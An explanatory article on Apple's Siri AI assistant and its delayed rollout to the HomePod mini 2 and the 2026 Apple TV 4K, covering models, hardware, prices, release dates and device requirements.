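# Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 and the 2026 Apple TV 4K: what Apple promised and what shipped

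## What is Siri AI, and why were Apple's home devices waiting for it?

Siri AI is a voice assistant that Apple announced on 8 June 2026 and released to the public on 14 September. It succeeds the Siri that Apple first put on the iPhone in 2011. The older assistant, classic Siri, remains on devices that cannot run Siri AI or whose owners have not switched it on. On 13 October Apple announced three home devices and advertised them all with Siri AI. HomeView is a home display. The HomePod mini 2 is a small voice-controlled speaker that replaces a 2020 model, and the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K is a box that plays streaming services on a television and replaces a 2022 model. The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman had been reporting since March that the new hardware was finished and that Apple was holding it back until the new Siri was ready.

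### What the new assistant does

Classic Siri mostly handles short commands. It can set timers, start playlists and send messages, according to Stuff's guide to the new version, and answer the occasional question.

Apple (2026) promises a good deal more from Siri AI. It can hold a conversation, so a user can ask a second question that makes sense only in the light of the first. It has world knowledge, which means general answers drawn from AI models and the web, such as where to see the next solar eclipse. It can also use personal context, that is, information from the user's own messages, mail, calendar and apps, to find the restaurant a friend recommended in a text or the confirmation number in an old hotel email. And it can act inside apps, for instance by drafting an email or by editing a set of photos and sharing them. Where there is a screen, it can take account of what is on it. (Apple's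 example is a text about a potluck: the user talks over with Siri what to bring, then adds a recipe to the Notes app.)

Pixel Envy's blog post *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* compares how classic Siri and Siri AI handled the same requests, including one about what was happening nearby that weekend. In 2018, classic Siri treated it as a request for the news and, after two rephrasings, fell back on a web search. In June 2026, Siri AI listed the events already in the blogger's calendar, then offered a ticketed show it had found in a marketing email. When asked "What is that event?", it showed the details and a button to open the message, and "How about San Francisco?" brought up that city's events for the weekend.

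This comparison is rough because its two halves are eight years apart and the second comes from one person in Calgary using the earliest test version. But the blogger said Siri had changed little in between, and Techlicious found the same improvement with a simpler task. Its tester asked for a 7:30 alarm, asked which other alarms were set around that time, and then told Siri to turn those on too. Siri AI did so without the tester repeating the times. The tester thought the old Siri would have lost track of the request once the exact times were left out.

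Siri AI did less well at taking actions in apps. When Pixel Envy asked it to book a table for two at a named restaurant, it never made the booking itself. On some attempts it said it could not, and on others it added the dinner to the calendar and offered to phone the restaurant. Techlicious called the new assistant a clear step up but unfinished, and found a couple of Apple's headline features still disappointing.

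### Where a request goes

Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, the set of AI models and features in Apple's operating systems that also summarises notifications, edits photos and proofreads text. Only some devices support Apple Intelligence. Those devices get it automatically with the 27.0 software updates, but their owners have to obtain Siri AI separately, so a phone can have Apple Intelligence and still use classic Siri.

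Part of the work on a request happens on the device. A component Apple calls the system orchestrator draws on the Spotlight index, the catalogue behind the device's own search, and on the App Toolbox, both of which work without sending anything off the device. If the request needs a larger model than the device can run, the device may send it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI requests. Apple promises that these servers use the data only to answer the request and then keep none of it, although the company may record the request's size, which feature it involved and how long it took. Apple Intelligence can also search the web for current information.

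Based on that description, the calendar entries in the weekend example would come from the phone's own index, the San Francisco events would come from a web search, and a model would write the answer.

Classic Siri also divided its work between device and server. Apple explains in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, that a user's audio goes to its servers unless the device can process it, and that it may keep transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier not tied to the user's account. Siri AI uses new models on both the device and the server, which Apple describes as a family of five, "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

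| Model | Where it runs | What Apple uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General work; 3 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size) |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | More expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | The bulk of server requests |
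| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, and tasks in which the model operates other software |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusual because Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where photos and apps are stored. A language model normally has to sit entirely in a device's working memory, but this one's 20 billion parameters would take up far too much of a phone's. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects the sections likely to be useful, and the device loads them into memory alongside a core that is always there. Only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. The selection happens once per prompt, with occasional changes during the answer, because flash is too slow to swap sections for every word.

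The published figures on the new models' quality are Apple's own. Its in-house graders compared written answers from the new models with answers from their 2025 predecessors. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of prompts and the older server model on 8.7 percent. For the small on-device models, they preferred the new one on 45.6 percent and the old one on 23.3 percent. This suggests that the server model improved more, but the figures don't show how Siri AI compares with a rival assistant or how well it handles a question called across a kitchen.

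Google's role in Siri AI caused some confusion in June. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told journalists that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, The Next Web reported. Yet Apple also says that it drew on the technology behind Gemini, Google's family of models. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, as saying that Apple refined its models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation, and it allowed Apple to use Gemini in developing Siri AI without making Gemini part of the product.

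Google also hosts the most capable of the five. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the software on those machines and will publish the code for outside inspection. It also said the protections there would reach full strength only gradually, over the summer test period. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google part of the system.

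Apple sets daily limits on features that depend on server models, including Siri AI, and plans to charge for expanded access.

### Two years late, and still a beta

Apple first previewed the more personal Siri in 2024, the year it introduced Apple Intelligence. According to CE Pro's *Apple Smart Home Hub Reportedly Delayed Again as Next-Gen Siri Development Continues*, it highlighted improved personalisation, awareness of what is on the screen and deeper interaction between apps. Apple later postponed these features to 2026, and in June of that year it announced a similar list. Stuff reported that executives have since said the company abandoned an earlier attempt because it was not delivering the experience they wanted, and rebuilt the assistant from scratch.

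The new date also slipped, at least inside the company. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said Apple had planned the new features for iOS 26.4, an iPhone update due in March. After trouble in testing, they said, Apple was considering spreading the features over later versions, some as late as iOS 27 in September. The delay also had legal consequences, and in May, according to ForkLog, Apple agreed to a $250 million settlement with consumers who accused it of overstating its AI features before the release of the iPhone 16.

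Then came the June announcement and the September release, and with them the word "beta" in two different meanings.

A developer beta is a test version of a whole operating system. Apple releases it to programmers first, then releases a public beta some weeks later and finally a finished version for everybody. The 2026 schedule was developer betas from 8 June, public betas in July and finished versions in the fall, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

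Apple confirmed on 9 September that Siri AI would keep its beta label in the finished operating systems, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) reported. Somebody who installed iOS 27 on 14 September might not get the assistant straight away, because users first had to join a waitlist, as AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) explained. Siri AI worked only in English until Apple added more languages on 26 October.

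Siri AI is in beta on every device that has it. But if a news story about the speaker says Siri AI is "in the developer beta," people running the speaker's ordinary public software may still have to wait for it.

### Finished hardware, reportedly

In June, Apple announced Siri AI for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. It did not list a speaker or television box, although it released a test version of tvOS 27, the Apple TV's new operating system, the same day.

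The home devices Apple was selling by then were old. It had introduced the HomePod mini in October 2020 and changed little afterwards except the colours, as MacRumors' *What's Happening With the HomePod Mini 2?* noted. The speaker used a chip from a 2019 watch. The Apple TV 4K dated from October 2022. Hall (2026), in *Apple TV 4K on track to break a record*, counted 1,304 days from its release to 31 May and calculated that if Apple waited until the fall, it would be the longest any Apple TV 4K had gone without an update.

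The usual explanation for the wait comes from Gurman and Bloomberg. The first account of 2026 was Bloomberg's report of 9 March, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI*. It is mainly about a different product, a home display with a 7-inch screen. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the display had been finished for several months and that Apple was holding it for the new Siri. The report described a new HomePod and a new Apple TV only as "tied to new artificial intelligence features", without calling either finished. Apple declined to comment.

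Gurman wrote in his 22 March newsletter that the new Apple TV and HomePod mini had been "ready" since the previous year and that Apple was waiting for the new Siri, according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Remain 'Ready' to Launch* (2026). iDrop News' *Apple TV 4K and HomePod Mini Updates May Finally Arrive This Fall* quotes him as saying on 31 May that the hardware "has been done for months", that employees at Apple's headquarters were already using both devices, and that the devices "were designed to launch in tandem with the new Siri". In July he described them as "nearly ready to launch" in the fall.

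Many sites repeated this explanation, but it is less well supported than that suggests. Nearly all of the coverage relies on one reporter, Gurman, and his unnamed sources, and none of it includes an explanation from Apple. The timing does fit, since Apple released Siri AI in September and announced both devices a month later, in the season Gurman had given. The motive is also plausible. Gurman had told readers to expect little beyond newer chips that could support the assistant, so without it Apple would have had little to advertise.

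According to earlier rumours, the Apple TV would have an A17 Pro chip, the oldest that supports Apple Intelligence, but the model Apple announced in October had the newer A19, as MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Are 'Nearly Ready to Launch'* shows. Either the rumour was wrong or the hardware was less final than "done" implies.

The delay is harder to explain for the speaker. In March, MacRumors expected the new HomePod mini to use a type of watch chip that it doubted could support the new Siri. If Apple did hold back a finished speaker so that it could launch with Siri AI, it abandoned that plan in the end. Apple said on 13 October that the assistant would come to the HomePod mini 2 in a software update after the speaker went on sale, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026).

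## What did Apple announce on 13 October 2026?

Apple made its announcements through press releases and product pages that day, without holding an event. MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026) gathered the news into one article. HomeView was the only product without a predecessor. It is a $299 home hub with a 7-inch screen on a speaker base, and it offers apps, widgets and personalised content for up to six people. Customers could order the HomePod mini 2 and the new Apple TV 4K from 13 October, but the speaker went on sale two weeks before the Apple TV.

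| | HomePod mini 2 | Apple TV 4K (fourth generation) |
|---|---|---|
| US price | $149 | $299 |
| On sale | 30 October | 13 November |
| Chip | S10 | A19 |
| Chip in the model it replaces | S5 | A15 |
| Microphones | Three | Three |
| Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi 6E | Wi-Fi 7 |

### The speaker

The HomePod mini 2 looks almost exactly like the original, a mesh-covered ball 3.3 inches tall with a flat, touch-sensitive top. It comes in white, midnight, blue, pink and green, with a matching woven power cord. According to MacRumors' buyer's guide, *HomePod mini 2*, the inside is much the same too. One full-range driver makes the sound, and two passive (unpowered) radiators move with the air inside the speaker to deepen the bass. The new model has one fewer microphone than the original.

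The main change is the S10 chip, which Apple first used in the Apple Watch Series 10. In the speaker, it analyses music as it plays and adjusts the loudness, the dynamic range (the gap between quiet and loud passages) and the movement of the driver and radiators. Apple calls this computational audio. If the guide is right about the other parts, any improvement in sound comes mostly from this processing. Viticci (2026), in *Apple Reveals HomePod mini 2 with New Colors, Richer Sound*, declined to judge Apple's claims about the sound before hearing the speaker.

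Apple also advertised Sound Glow, which turns the top of the speaker into a light display. It pulses with the bass and treble and takes its colours from the album artwork. Background sounds such as rain have their own animations, though Viticci noticed a footnote on Apple's site suggesting that these need an iPhone with Apple Intelligence.

Reports conflict on whether Sound Glow is new hardware. Viticci wrote that Apple had re-engineered the top panel for it, while MacRumors lists the feature for the original HomePod mini as well. If MacRumors is right, owners of the original don't need to replace it to get the lights. The lights would also be of no use to the software developer Michael Tsai, who wrote in a blog post that the household's HomePod sits too high for anyone to see the top.

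With Sound Recognition, the speaker listens for a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm and notifies the user's iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch if it detects one. This gives people with ordinary alarms a warning when they are away from home.

The HomePod mini 2 can also be a Mac's default speaker, alone or in a stereo pair, if the Mac has Wi-Fi 6E or later. It can act as a hub for smart-home accessories, and its built-in temperature and humidity sensors can trigger automations.

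### The television box

Apple (2026) says the A19's main processor is up to 50 percent faster than the previous generation's, and its graphics processor up to twice as fast. The company credits the new chip with quicker navigation and smoother animations, which are real but modest benefits on a device that mostly plays video.

The A19 also has a dedicated decoder for AV1 video, so the main processor does not have to do that work. AV1 compresses video more than older formats do, which lets a streaming service send the same quality over a slower connection or better quality over the same one.

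A bigger change for Siri is that the box now has microphones, so users can say "Siri" or "Hey Siri" without the remote, which they spoke into on earlier models. The three far-field microphones are designed to pick up a voice from across the room, and the box uses echo cancellation to separate that voice from whatever is playing.

The new Siri Remote keeps the old design but works with Find My, Apple's system for locating lost devices. An iPhone can show the remote's distance and direction, and the remote can play a sound.

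Some of the new AI features have little to do with talking to Siri. The Apple TV, like the HomePod mini 2, can act as a home hub, and Apple says Apple Intelligence will describe what security cameras have recorded and summarise notifications in the Home app. The Apple TV has no USB-C port for a video-call camera, which irritated one early commenter given the new price.

### Four speakers around the television

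The two products also work together. Apple TV owners could already pair two HomePods for stereo. With the fourth-generation box, they can use four for surround sound, two in front of the viewer and two behind.

Each speaker's timing and volume need adjusting, because people rarely sit exactly in the middle of four speakers. Sound takes about three milliseconds to travel a metre, so a viewer at one end of a sofa would hear the nearest speaker first and loudest. Apple says the speakers and the Apple TV detect where each speaker stands in the room and make these adjustments automatically.

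All four speakers can be HomePod mini 2s, or all four can be the larger second-generation HomePod, which costs $349. A household can also use a pair of each, with one pair in front and the other behind. Apple's picture shows the larger speakers in front. The original HomePod mini is not on Apple's list, so somebody who owns two could not use them as the rear speakers behind a new pair.

Four HomePod mini 2s and the box come to $895 at the announced prices. With two larger HomePods in front, the total is $1,295.

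The same four speakers also have a setting called Whole Room Audio, for parties or watching sport. It sends the same stereo channel to diagonally opposite speakers, so the front left and rear right speakers play the same thing. People should be reasonably close to both a left and a right channel wherever they stand in the room.

### The prices

Apple priced the HomePod mini 2 at $149. The original HomePod mini had sold for $99 until June 2026, when Apple raised its price to $129, according to MacRumors' guide. The new model therefore cost $20 more than the original did after the June increase, and about 50% more than it did before.

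MacRumors and several other outlets give the Apple TV's price as $299. MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils $299 next-gen Apple TV 4K* (2026), mostly a reprint of the press release, adds that the device has 128GB of storage and that customers can pay $49.83 a month for six months. Levytam (2026), in *New Apple TV 4K With A19 and Siri AI Now Available*, reported the same price on the day the device went on sale.

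The evidence for the previous price is much weaker. Before the new model appeared, a 9to5Mac commenter complained that the Apple TV had gone up by 50 percent and mentioned spending $200 on a streaming box, which would put the earlier price at a little over $130. If these figures are roughly right, the new model raised the price by about 50 percent again, and the price more than doubled within the year.

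At $299, the 2026 Apple TV 4K costs as much as HomeView, which has its own screen and speaker. In *Apple TV 4K 2026*, Tsai (2026) considered switching to Amazon's $40 Fire TV Stick, though mainly out of frustration with the Apple TV's software. Tsai also quotes another early critic, who thought Apple should at least have kept the 64GB model on sale at a lower price.

### What Apple promised about Siri AI

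Apple used nearly the same words about Siri AI for both products. It opened the speaker's press release by describing the device as "featuring Siri AI, gorgeous new colors, and enhanced audio experiences" (Tsai, 2026, *HomePod mini 2*). In the Apple TV's release, Apple wrote that the box "features Siri AI" and, in the headline, called it "supercharged by Siri AI".

Apple promised the same Siri AI abilities on the HomePod mini 2 as on the Apple TV 4K, but described Siri AI on the speaker as "coming to HomePod mini 2 in a future software update".

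Christoffel (2026), in *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won't have Siri AI at launch*, called Siri AI a major selling point of the speaker and said that Apple had left the delay to the fine print. That is a little harsh as a description of the press release, which mentions the delay in its second sentence. The speaker's product page, Apple's *HomePod mini 2*, mentions it in a short note directly below the slogan "Meet Siri AI. More personal. More powerful." The note also warns of usage limits. Steele (2026), in *Apple updates the HomePod mini with more audio features and new colors*, mentioned the delay in the story's summary line.

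Still, "featuring" is an odd word for something a product will not have when it goes on sale, and it could easily mislead people. MacRumors' *Apple Announces $149 HomePod Mini 2 With Siri AI* (2026) opened by describing the speaker as "equipped with Siri AI". Three hours later, the site told readers in a separate story not to expect the assistant on 30 October.

Apple did not say when the update would come, using only the phrases "available later" and "a future software update". Some coverage sounded more definite. Christoffel wrote that Siri AI would arrive "soon", and MacRumors wrote in its guide that it would come "in the near future". According to MacRumors, Apple would at first offer the assistant only in English and only in the United States, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

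Apple mentions no such delay in the main text of the Apple TV release. It describes Siri AI in the present tense, including a full-screen version for the television, and says that with a suitable iPhone the assistant "can now" draw on personal context. A customer who ordered the box on 13 October had good reason to expect Siri AI on it when sales began on 13 November.

Apple also made a promise to owners of older Apple TV boxes, which few of them can have expected. In June, T3's *Apple TV quietly gets a major update, but older models miss out* had predicted that nearly all existing models would not get Siri AI, because even the chip in the 2022 box was unlikely to be compatible. By August, eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro* (2026) had reported traces of a new Siri component in a test version of tvOS 27, but Apple had still announced nothing for the Apple TV.

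On the day it introduced the new Apple TV 4K, Apple also said that the second- and third-generation models would get Siri AI in beta with tvOS 27.2 (Charlton, 2026, *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence and Siri AI*). Someone in the household would need an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence to set it up. AppleInsider's *That five-year-old Apple TV 4K is getting Siri AI* (2026) pointed out that the update covered boxes dating back to 2021 and spared their owners a $299 purchase.

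Apple said its 27.2 software update would also bring Siri AI, the feature in the new Apple TV 4K's headline, to the models it replaced. It did not say which software version would bring Siri AI to the HomePod mini 2. The speaker shipped with HomePod Software 27.2, which has the same version number as the Apple TV update but did not include Siri AI.

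## When did Siri AI reach each device?

The fourth-generation Apple TV 4K had Siri AI when it went on sale on 13 November 2026, and two older models got it the same day. The HomePod mini 2 had gone on sale two weeks earlier without it. Developers could first try Siri AI on the speaker on 30 November. As of 4 December, Apple had not yet released the finished software that would bring it to everyone else.

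The version numbers make this sequence hard to follow. Apple released two different versions of the Apple TV software as 27.2, and only one had Siri AI switched on. It then released two updates numbered 27.2.1, one for the Apple TV that added Siri AI and one for the speaker that did not.

### Two versions of tvOS 27.2

Signs of a new Siri for the Apple TV appeared in test software over the summer, and more followed in the fall. *tvOS 27.2 beta hints at Siri AI coming to new Apple TV* (Chawake, 2026) reported on 6 October that the third beta of tvOS 27.2 contained an Apple Intelligence setting and a new framework (a body of shared code) for Siri messaging. Such code is good evidence that a company is working on a feature, but it gives little indication of when customers will get it.

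A week later Apple announced the new Apple TV 4K. By the next morning, Henderson (2026) had asked T3's readers in *Hold on, your existing Apple TV 4K is getting a Siri AI* whether they needed to upgrade, since their existing boxes were also due to get Siri AI.

Apple released the promised version, tvOS 27.2, to the public on 26 October, but without Siri AI for those boxes. A MacRumors report quoted in *tvOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) highlighted the addition of four-speaker surround sound, which was partly for a box that was not yet on sale.

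On 2 November Apple released tvOS 27.2 again, but only for the fourth-generation Apple TV. This release was a different build, or compiled copy of the software, with the code 24K154. A leaker who posts on X as pdfu said that it enabled Siri AI on the new box, and that only Apple's internal builds had done so before.

At that point, the only evidence for the claim was one person's account of software for an unreleased device. *Apple ships new tvOS 27.2 build for upcoming Apple TV 4K* (Chawake, 2026) said only that the build was "potentially enabling Siri AI" before the device went on sale. Reviews soon provided better evidence.

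### The new Apple TV on its first day

Several outlets published reviews of the new Apple TV 4K on 12 November, the day before customers could get one. TechRadar's *I reviewed the new Apple TV 4K (4th Gen)* describes ten days of testing the device "with Siri AI". Ten days before publication was 2 November, the date of the special build, which fits pdfu's account. The reviewer must have used the assistant, because the review calls it far too inconsistent to be a useful upgrade.

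What Hi-Fi?'s *I've tested Apple's new Apple TV 4K against the previous model* was more positive, and listed hands-free control through Siri AI as one of the reasons to buy the device. AppleInsider's *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* (2026) also described a personalised AI assistant as part of the product.

Tom's Guide's *Apple TV 4K (4th generation) review*, published that day, says that the box has the new Siri, but that the assistant falls well short of Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ at finding something to watch. The subtitle, "Still waiting on Siri", refers to this shortfall, though it could be misread as saying that Apple had left the assistant out.

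Accounts from after the release agree with the reviews, which matters because a company can give reviewers software that buyers have to wait for. iMagazine's *Aktualizacja tvOS i HomePod OS 27.2.1* (2026), a Polish report from 16 November, describes Siri AI on the Apple TV as having debuted with the fourth-generation box.

Apple's support page leaves a small doubt about which software the new box needed. TecStudio's *Apple TV 4K antigos devem receber Siri com IA no tvOS 27.2.1* (2026) reported on the morning of 13 November that the page listed tvOS 27.2.1 and a second-generation or later Apple TV 4K as the requirements for Siri AI. Read strictly, that includes the new model, so build 24K154 would not have been enough. But the same article cites 9to5Mac's report that a version of tvOS 27.2 enabled Siri AI on the new box, and the reviewers' experience supports this.

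On either reading, someone who bought the new Apple TV 4K on 13 November could have Siri AI that day, because Apple also released tvOS 27.2.1 that day for every Apple TV 4K that can run tvOS 27. The HomePod mini 2 is the only one of the two products that Apple sold without Siri AI.

### The older boxes got it the same day

The update for the older boxes arrived with little warning. When TecStudio published its article at 11:44 a.m. in Brazil, Apple had named tvOS 27.2.1 on its support page but had not released it. 9to5Mac had noticed that the Apple TV was missing from a round of updates earlier in the week, and guessed that its update would come that Friday or early the next week. Less than seven hours after TecStudio's article, *Update your Apple TV 4K now to add Siri AI* (Hardy, 2026) told Cult of Mac's readers to install it.

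tvOS 27.2.1 was a substantial update, although iMagazine remarked that a number like that suggests a minor repair. According to *tvOS 27.2.1 Release Notes* (Levytam, 2026), Apple's notes for the update include Siri AI, improved search and personal context. They also include four-speaker sound, which owners had already received in tvOS 27.2.

Apple therefore kept its promise to these owners, but one version late. Owners who installed tvOS 27.2 on its release day expecting the feature had to wait another 18 days. That is a short delay for a free update to a 2021 box, and much less serious than selling a new product without its headline feature.

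Apple does not seem to have explained the change. It may have wanted the new box to go on sale before the older ones got the same assistant, which would also explain the gap in that week's updates. Or the software for the older boxes may have needed more work, which would fit the dates equally well.

According to iMagazine, owners of second- and third-generation boxes have to turn on Siri AI themselves after installing tvOS 27.2.1. They do this by going to Settings > General > Siri and choosing "Siri AI (Beta)", which starts a download. Otherwise, classic Siri stays in place. The household also needs a paired iPhone or similar device that already has Siri AI enabled. *tvOS 27.2.1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes MacRumors as saying that although Apple offers the update more widely, the second and third generations are the older models that gain Siri AI from it.

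So owners of those boxes could start using Siri AI from 13 November, and many may have installed the update without noticing any change. tvOS 27.2.1 itself is a finished public release, despite the word "Beta" in the menu.

### The speaker got an update without Siri AI

Apple also released HomePod Software 27.2.1 on 13 November. HomePod mini 2 owners had been waiting two weeks for the "future software update" that Apple had promised. They had some reason to hope this was it, because it had the same version number as the update that had just brought Siri AI to older Apple TVs.

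The update turned out to be an ordinary maintenance release. iMagazine reported that Apple's notes mentioned only bug fixes, and pdfu said that the update did not contain Siri AI. MacRumors, quoted in Tsai's *audioOS 27.2.1* (2026), reported the same and added that Apple's website still described the feature as coming in a future update, with no date.

MacRumors and iMagazine both relied on pdfu for this claim about the speaker, as the early reports about the new Apple TV had done. The claim was much safer than those reports, because people had owned the HomePod mini 2 for two weeks and could check, and Apple would hardly have kept promising a feature it had just delivered. *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1* (Levytam, 2026) also described Siri AI on the speaker as still to come.

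By then Apple was already testing its next software updates. According to MacRumors' *First iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), developers received the first 27.3 betas on 3 November and public testers received them two days later. These betas let Siri AI do more in and across Apple's own apps on the iPhone, and let other developers create actions for it. The speaker was not included until the third round of betas.

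Siri AI first reached the HomePod mini 2 in beta on Monday 30 November, a month after the speaker went on sale. Schwarzenbach (2026) reported in *Siri AI startet auf HomePod mini 2* that the third betas of iOS 27.3 and of the speaker's software enabled it. Both betas were necessary, so a tester who updated the speaker but left the iPhone on its ordinary software would still have had classic Siri.

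### "Now has Siri AI"

Some of the headlines that followed suggested that Apple had completed the rollout. AppleInsider published *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026) on 30 November. Two days later, T3 published *Apple's HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI* (Morgan, 2026), with a line below the headline telling readers they could "finally use Siri AI" on the speaker.

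Both outlets mentioned the beta. AppleInsider says in its description of the story that the beta lets developers talk to Siri AI on the speaker. Morgan warns of "a catch" in the full headline and mentions beta updates in the summary at the top of the article. But someone who saw only the headlines would probably have concluded that a HomePod mini 2 bought in a shop and updated in the usual way now had Siri AI, when on 2 December it still had classic Siri.

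Siri AI is labeled "beta" even on finished software, so the label was of limited help in identifying test versions. In this case, the speaker and the phone were both running test versions of their entire operating systems.

The headline of Levytam (2026), *HomePod mini 2 Gains Siri AI in Latest Developer Betas*, makes clear that the feature arrived in betas, but the story's description credits the beta with "fulfilling a promise Apple made at launch". That is premature, because Apple made the promise to people who bought the speaker, and most of them do not run test software.

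The T3 headline was at least slightly closer to the truth than AppleInsider's, because access had widened by then. Apple released the third public betas, including one for the HomePod, on Tuesday 1 December, according to TecStudio's *Apple libera beta pública 3 do iPadOS 27.3* (2026). From that day, owners in supported countries could get Siri AI on the speaker by joining the free public test programme and installing the betas on both the speaker and a suitable iPhone.

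For most people that is a poor trade, since it means putting unfinished software on the phone they use every day. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) describes a bug in the second 27.3 beta: when asked certain questions, Siri AI could reveal sensitive app content that users had locked behind Face ID or a passcode. Apple listed the bug as fixed in the third beta, and Gizchina advised people who were not already testing to wait for the final version.

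### Has 27.3 reached the public?

Siri AI had not reached either device by 4 December, when Gizchina reported that Apple had promised iOS 27.3 for December without naming a day. HomePod mini 2 owners need the finished versions of both iOS 27.3 and HomePod Software 27.3 to use Siri AI.

Most forecasts were for mid-December. TecStudio reported that 9to5Mac expected release candidates in the week of 7 December and the final versions soon afterwards. A release candidate is the version Apple intends to release to everybody unless testers find a serious fault. Schwarzenbach also expected a mid-December release, and thought the build number of the Mac beta suggested that a release candidate would come soon.

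Gizchina suggested that the update would come out between 11 and 14 December, based on Apple's habits. The equivalent updates came out on 11 December in 2023 and 2024 and on 12 December in 2025. But Gizchina also noted that the release candidate normally appears about a week before the final version. On that schedule, a release candidate on Monday 7 December would put the final version around the 14th, at the end of Gizchina's range. A release on the 11th would leave less time than usual for final testing.

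Even on 11 December, the speaker would have been on sale for six weeks without its advertised assistant. By 14 December, two months would have passed since Apple announced the speaker.

### Promise and delivery

The table shows how things stood on 4 December 2026.

| Device | Apple's promise on 13 October | On sale | Siri AI available | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple TV 4K, fourth generation | Siri AI as a main feature, with no delay mentioned | 13 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 | tvOS 27.2 (build 24K154), followed by 27.2.1 the same day |
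| Apple TV 4K, third generation | Siri AI with tvOS 27.2 | 2022 | 13 November 2026, if the owner turns it on | tvOS 27.2.1 |
| Apple TV 4K, second generation | Siri AI with tvOS 27.2 | 2021 | 13 November 2026, if the owner turns it on | tvOS 27.2.1 |
| HomePod mini 2 | Siri AI in a future update, with no date | 30 October 2026 | Developers: 30 November 2026. Public testers: 1 December 2026. Everybody else: not yet | HomePod Software 27.3 beta 3, with iOS 27.3 beta 3 on the iPhone |

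## What does each device need to run Siri AI?

The HomePod mini 2 needs an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence to run Siri AI. Older Apple TVs also need a second device nearby, but the published rules don't make entirely clear whether the new one does. Apple does not offer Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 in most countries.

### Why memory matters

A device running a language model keeps the model's parameters in working memory, where the processor can reach them quickly, because it has to work through them to produce each word of an answer. The smallest of Apple's new models has 3 billion parameters, which would take up 6GB at 16 bits each, or 1.5GB at 4 bits, a common level of compression.

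Apple does not publish how much memory the HomePod mini 2 has, but MacRumors' *HomePod Mini 2's Amount of RAM Confirmed* (2026) puts it at 2GB. The figure is plausible because the Apple Watch Series 10, which has the same S10 chip, also has 2GB, as Patrick Bergmann (2026) pointed out on the German site Apfelpage. At 4 bits per parameter, Apple's smallest model would leave about half a gigabyte for everything else the speaker runs, including its operating system and music processing. Apple could compress the model further, but that usually makes the answers worse.

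A later MacRumors report, quoted by Tsai, gives 8GB as the minimum for "dedicated Siri AI", apparently meaning Siri AI that runs without another device's help. Apple instead lists the products that qualify, and the oldest iPhone on the list is the 15 Pro. The list excludes the iPhone 14 Pro, whose chip is the source of the speaker's chip design, according to MacRumors' buyer's guide. The speaker therefore falls well short of a phone that also does not qualify.

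The Apple Watch shows how Apple gets around this. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026), the Series 10 supports Siri AI when a capable iPhone is nearby. Apple Intelligence takes up to 1.5GB of storage on a watch, compared with up to 8GB on most supported phones and up to 14GB on the most powerful devices. The watch evidently stores smaller models, or fewer of them, and relies on the phone or Apple's servers for the rest. The speaker has the same chip and memory, so it probably does something similar.

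### What happens to a request

Apple's US product page gives two sample requests that would take different routes. "What's something fun to do nearby?" needs world knowledge, while "what time did Mom say she was coming over?" needs personal context.

Both start the same way, according to Apple's documentation. The speaker listens for "Siri" or "Hey Siri", and Apple promises that nothing anyone says leaves the home until the speaker hears either phrase or someone touches the top. The request then carries a random identifier instead of the user's Apple Account.

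The question about things to do most likely goes straight from the speaker to Apple's servers. A large model there answers it, searching the web for current events, and sends the answer back for the speaker to read out. Apple does not describe this route for the speaker, but it is a fairly good inference. MacRumors says that personal-context requests need a paired phone or tablet, and does not say the same of general questions. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 reveals Apple TV 4K, HomePod may get powerful new features* also describes an "Apple Intelligence Report" for the Apple TV and HomePod in a test version of the Home app. On an iPhone, the report of that name lists the requests the phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, so a version for the speaker would make most sense if the speaker sends such requests too.

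However, MacRumors' guide describes a connected device as necessary "for processing power", which could mean that even general questions pass through somebody's phone. If so, the speaker might stop answering them whenever the phone's owner goes out. Neither Apple nor MacRumors mentions such a serious limitation.

The question about Mom has to involve a phone, because her message is on the phone and the speaker has no copy. The steps are probably these:

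1. The speaker works out whose voice it has heard and passes the request to that person's iPhone.
2. The iPhone searches its own index and finds the message.
3. A model writes a short answer. If the phone's own model cannot manage this, the phone may send the question and the relevant text to Private Cloud Compute.
4. The phone returns the answer, and the speaker reads it aloud.

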